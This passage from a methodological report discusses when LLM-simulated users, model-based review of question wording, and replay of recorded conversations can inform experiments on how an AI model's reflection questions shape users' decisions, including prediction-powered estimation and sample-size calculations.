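The researchers' remedy is to specify more of the person's history before the question appears. They ask the simulated user for further facts in both arms, pick one of the answers at random for each persona, add it to the prompt in both arms, and rerun the experiment. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes widened the difference between the arms. Adding facts related to the topic usually narrowed it, although one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved in the conversations about books and films. For the nurse, the useful facts would be how long she has lived in the city, who she would leave behind and whether she had been looking for a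 new job. Pohl and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since a person's starting opinion helped their models but age and personality did not.

The remedy can't guarantee an unbiased result, because no prompt can describe a whole person and the auditor can't be sure which omissions matter. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already traced the problem to ambiguous prompts and warned against hiding the experiment's design from the model. An auditor could follow their advice by telling the model that the assistant picks its question at random, so that the question reveals nothing about the nurse. But the prompt would then disclose that this is an experiment on wording, which real users wouldn't know, and the model might give the result the auditor seemed to expect.

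## How can simulated users be used without replacing real ones?

Simulated users can help a developer decide which questions to test on people first, and their conclusions can slightly reduce the number of real users an experiment needs. Replaying recorded conversations can show how the assistant's questions vary. Nobody seems to have tried any of this on reflection questions. A developer can't yet trust simulated users to measure how much a question's wording changes people's conclusions.

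### Can simulated people show which questions to test first?

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tried to predict how new survey questions would compare with one another before anyone had answered them. They used an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. For each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 a profile of the person and the person's answers to 258 questions. Playing that person, the model then answered 22 questions that the 2026 survey would add.

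The researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before the survey of 1,161 residents began. The model therefore can't have learned the residents' answers in training, as it might have with a published experiment.

For each question, the researchers predicted the average answer, the variance of the answers and the differences between groups of residents. These quantities help a survey designer choose questions, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way takes up space and adds little information. The researchers ranked the questions by each quantity and compared the simulated and real rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

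| Questions ranked by | Simulated and real rankings | Rankings from two halves of the real sample | Approximate score of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| City against county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black against White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Full-time workers against unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
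| Conservatives against liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The third column shows how much chance limits these scores. The researchers randomly split the real respondents into two halves 1,000 times, each time ranking the questions in each half and correlating the two rankings. The halves agreed almost perfectly on the average answers, so the shortfall from 0.98 to 0.71 is the model's error. They agreed much less on the gap between conservatives and liberals, because the two groups differed so little on these questions that ranking the questions by gap produced mostly noise.

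The agreement between halves understates how well a prediction could score, because both halves contain sampling noise and a prediction doesn't. If the halves correlate at r, a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample at about √(2r/(1 + r)), shown in the last column. For ideology that is 0.72, so noise can't fully explain a score of 0.08.

The scores are also imprecise. With only 22 questions, the 95 percent interval for the average-answer score runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The researchers also found that their code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions before they registered the predictions. The table uses the repaired predictions. With the predictions as registered, the score was 0.62 for average answers and 0.36 for ideology, and the result for employment no longer met the researchers' threshold.

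Bafna and colleagues recommend screening questions with simulation first, then testing the most promising ones in interviews and pilot surveys. That seems reasonable for surveys like this one, but a developer of an assistant will seldom have 258 earlier answers from each user. The simulated residents also made mistakes that matter for reflection questions. Only 4 percent said they knew nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, compared with 56 percent of real residents. Simulated users who rarely admit to not knowing something could make it hard to spot a question that leaves people with nothing to say.

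### Why a good ranking doesn't predict a wording effect

The Baltimore questions covered subjects as different as cycling and fear of deportation, so their average answers were far apart. Two wordings of one question may differ by only a few points. Suppose a developer writes 30 pairs of questions, each pair being two wordings of one question, and ranks all 60 by where users finish on the job scale. A simulator that gave the same result for both wordings in every pair could still get nearly the whole order right, because the subjects differ much more than the wordings do.

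The model's typical error for an average answer was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 points on the job scale. That is more than twice the 2.5-point gap that the experiment proposed for the two regret questions should detect. The errors would cancel if the model were equally wrong about both wordings, but Bafna and colleagues didn't test this and left the effects of alternative wordings to future work.

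Their results for group differences are another reason for caution. The model often predicted which group would score higher, but not which questions would divide Black and White residents most (a correlation of −0.05 when the researchers ignored direction). An auditor looking for the most influential wordings needs to know which gaps are largest.

A developer could test whether simulated gaps predict real ones by registering the simulated gap for each of 30 pairs of question versions before running the experiment on people. In a small experiment, noise in the human results would limit the correlation that even a perfect simulator could reach. If real gaps vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each version has 25 users with a measure taken beforehand that correlates at 0.8 with their conclusions, that limit would be only about 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 300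 users per version.

Until someone runs such a test, the developer should also check with real users some of the questions for which simulation finds no problem, because otherwise it won't learn what the simulation missed. With 300 pairs, it could test the 20 with the largest simulated gaps and 10 drawn at random from the other 280. It would then count each of those 10 as 28 pairs when estimating the average gap across all 300.

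### Can a language model review the wording?

A developer can also ask a model to look for faults in a draft question instead of answering it. Olivos and Liu (2024), in *ChatGPTest*, gave GPT-4 a student's question about how often people spend time in natural environments, with the options "never", "1-2 days a week" and "3-4 days a week". The model flagged that there was no option for someone who went more often. With a slightly different prompt, it also reported an overlap between the options that didn't exist. In another question, it replaced "4 weeks" with the vaguer "past month". Olivos and Liu gave examples but no success rate, and proposed this kind of review as a step before testing on people.

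*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) describes a test on 20 questions with deliberately planted faults and, for comparison, seven sound questions from the European Social Survey. The best method, which had a model simulate a cognitive interview, found 75 percent of the faults and raised few false alarms. Reviewing a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. However, results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Open-weight models found more faults but were much worse at telling faulty questions from sound ones. Seven sound questions are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate well.

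In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 apply a checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions to each of 118 draft questions. The students who wrote the questions and an expert applied the same checklist. GPT-4 agreed with the people about as well as the students agreed with the expert. It flagged fewer problems than the students, who flagged fewer than the expert. It was especially likely to miss questions that tempt people to give answers that make them look good.

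That weakness matters for the job questions, since users may hold back embarrassing reasons. But the expert's list doesn't prove which faults are real, because experts also disagree with one another. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

A model reviewer will probably notice that "if you stayed" sets no time limit and that both job questions assume regret, but its review can't show how many users will read "stayed" as one more year. The developer could measure a reviewer's skill by giving it a mix of sound reflection questions and ones with faults like these planted in them. The developer should also ask the reviewer which option each question favors, because a checklist for surveys might not cover that.

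### What can replaying real conversations show?

Replay avoids unrealistic users by reusing what real people typed. The developer takes a recorded conversation, stops just before one of the assistant's replies, and has the model write that reply again, perhaps under a different instruction. The conversation up to that point stays the same.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used replay to study how a user's phrasing changes an assistant's reply. In their main study, 111 people solved a puzzle from the board game Othello with an assistant's help and then two more puzzles alone. People who more often explained their thinking did better alone, and people who more often asked for the next move did worse. These were only correlations, since people chose what to type.

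The researchers then had a language model change one aspect of real messages while keeping the earlier conversation and the board position fixed. For example, "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?", a question about the last move. This kind of change raised the share of replies that described the board from 16 to 94 percent across 32 pairs of messages. Turning a question about one possible move into a request for the best move raised the share of replies naming the best move from 46 to 94 percent across 149 pairs. Both changes raised these shares with all four assistant models, by 42 to 82 points for the first and 18 to 55 points for the second, depending on the model.

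Language models also coded the replies. They agreed well with a person on naming the best move (a kappa of 0.81) but only moderately on describing the board (0.51). Coding errors alone are unlikely to explain a jump of 78 points, but a developer looking for smaller changes in reflection questions would need more reliable codes.

The same study shows why real messages are worth collecting. Before trying replay, the researchers had simulated players hold 270 complete conversations. The odds that the assistant named the best move were more than twice as high when a simulated player had just reasoned aloud, but less than half as high when a real player had.

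In the pilot, a developer could replay existing conversations instead of collecting new ones to check whether the two instructions, to ask about gains or about what the user would leave behind, change the assistant's questions. With the users' permission, it might replay each of 200 conversations about job offers several times under each instruction, then give the results to coders who don't know which instruction produced them. Replaying many conversations a few times is better than replaying a few many times, because users describe their offers so differently.

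Replay can also extend the mirrored test beyond the assistant's first reply. The developer would change "I'm leaning toward taking it" to "I'm leaning toward turning it down" in the middle of a real conversation and compare the questions the assistant asks next. Someone has to check each rewritten conversation, because an earlier message such as "I can't wait to move" may contradict the change.

Replay can't show how users would have responded to a different question. If the recorded assistant asked about friends and the replayed one asks about salary, the user's next message, "I'd miss our Thursday dinners", no longer fits. The developer has to stop there or let a model write the user's reply, which brings back the problems of simulated users. Li, Bianchi and colleagues likewise claim only that phrasing changes the assistant's next reply, not that it changes how well people play later. Recorded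 conversations also come from people who used the old version, so if a new question would lead people into subjects they never raised before, there are no such conversations to replay.

### Correcting simulated conclusions with real ones

Bafna and colleagues suggest that researchers could combine simulated rankings with small human pilots, using methods that correct a model's predictions with human data. One such method, prediction-powered estimation, can be applied to a single arm of the job experiment.

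Suppose n real users talk with the assistant and finish with conclusions Yᵢ. From what the researcher knew about each user before the chat, a model produces a simulated conclusion Fᵢ. The researcher also has descriptions of N other people from the same population, who never talk with the assistant, and produces a simulated conclusion F̃ⱼ for each. The estimated average conclusion is:

estimate = λ × Σ F̃ⱼ/N + Σ (Yᵢ − λFᵢ)/n

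The first term is the simulated estimate, and the second is a correction from users who have both a real and a simulated conclusion. The weight λ sets how much the simulation counts. When λ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary average of the real users' conclusions.

For example, suppose the simulated conclusions of the wider population average 68 after the "missing" question. The real users average 58, their simulated copies average 69, and λ is 0.3. The estimate is 0.3 × 68 + 58 − 0.3 × 69 = 57.7. The simulation is about 10 points too high, but this error mostly cancels because it appears in both simulated averages. The estimate is 0.3 points below the real users' average because the simulated averages differ by one point, which suggests that this sample leaned slightly more toward leaving than the population does.

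If σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the real and simulated conclusions and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = λ²σ_F²/N + (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²)/n

With unlimited simulated data, the first term disappears and the best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F. The variance is then:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_Y²/n

The human sample can therefore shrink by a proportion ρ² without losing precision. A correlation of 0.3 between people's conclusions and the conclusions simulated for them reduces the sample by 9 percent, so an experiment that needed 1,570 users per arm would need about 1,430. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 25 percent.

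A badly chosen weight can increase the variance. With a correlation of 0.3 and equal standard deviations, giving the simulation full weight (λ = 1) makes the variance 40 percent larger than ignoring the simulation would. The simulated data also have to describe different people, so ten runs of the model on the same profile don't count as ten people. If N is only as large as n, the saving falls from 9 to 4.5 percent.

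### Why the gain shrinks when there is a pre-measure

A pre-measure that correlates at r with users' conclusions already multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², leaving 565 users per arm when r = 0.8. A simulation can then reduce the sample further only by predicting something the pre-measure doesn't, and much of what a model can predict about a person's conclusion comes from their initial view.

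The additional saving is the square of the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between real and simulated conclusions after the researcher accounts for the pre-measure. If s is the correlation between the simulated conclusion and the pre-measure, then:

partial correlation = (ρ − r × s)/√((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.8 and both ρ and s at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.06/0.57, or about 0.105. The additional saving is about 1 percent, or six users per arm. Giving the model the pre-measure would make its simulated conclusions more accurate but wouldn't necessarily increase the saving, because the regression already uses that information. A researcher who can ask one question before the chat should do that first.

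Simulation might be more useful for dealing with variation in the effect of wording from one pair of questions to another, which the pre-measure can't address. The researcher could simulate the gap for thousands of pairs, test 30 of them on people and apply the same correction, with pairs in place of users. If simulated and true gaps had a correlation of 0.5 across pairs, testing 30 pairs would reduce this source of uncertainty as much as testing 40 without simulation. Nobody has measured that correlation for reflection questions, and the Baltimore rankings don't provide it.

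### When are human data indispensable?

Researchers need real users for any claim about what users understood, felt, concluded or did after a particular question. This includes the claim that two wordings make no difference, because a simulator that ignores wording would never show a difference. The correction formula also needs real users' conclusions for both wordings. A correction from the "missing" arm can't be used for the simulated "losing" arm, and one from the job questions can't be used for questions about divorce.

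Simulation alone is enough to decide which questions to test first with real people, as long as researchers also test a random sample of the questions in which it finds no problems. Replaying recorded conversations is enough on its own to support claims about what the assistant asks next in those conversations. If a question seems too risky to try on volunteers who have agreed to a study, a reassuring simulation does not justify asking the public.

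Replay can also help a developer decide when to collect human data again. After updating the model, the developer can replay the conversations from its last experiment. If the assistant's questions now make different assumptions or favor different options, the old results no longer describe the product, and the developer should repeat the experiment with people. If the questions are much the same, the old results are probably still a fair guide, though the developer should rerun a small human test from time to time because its users change too.
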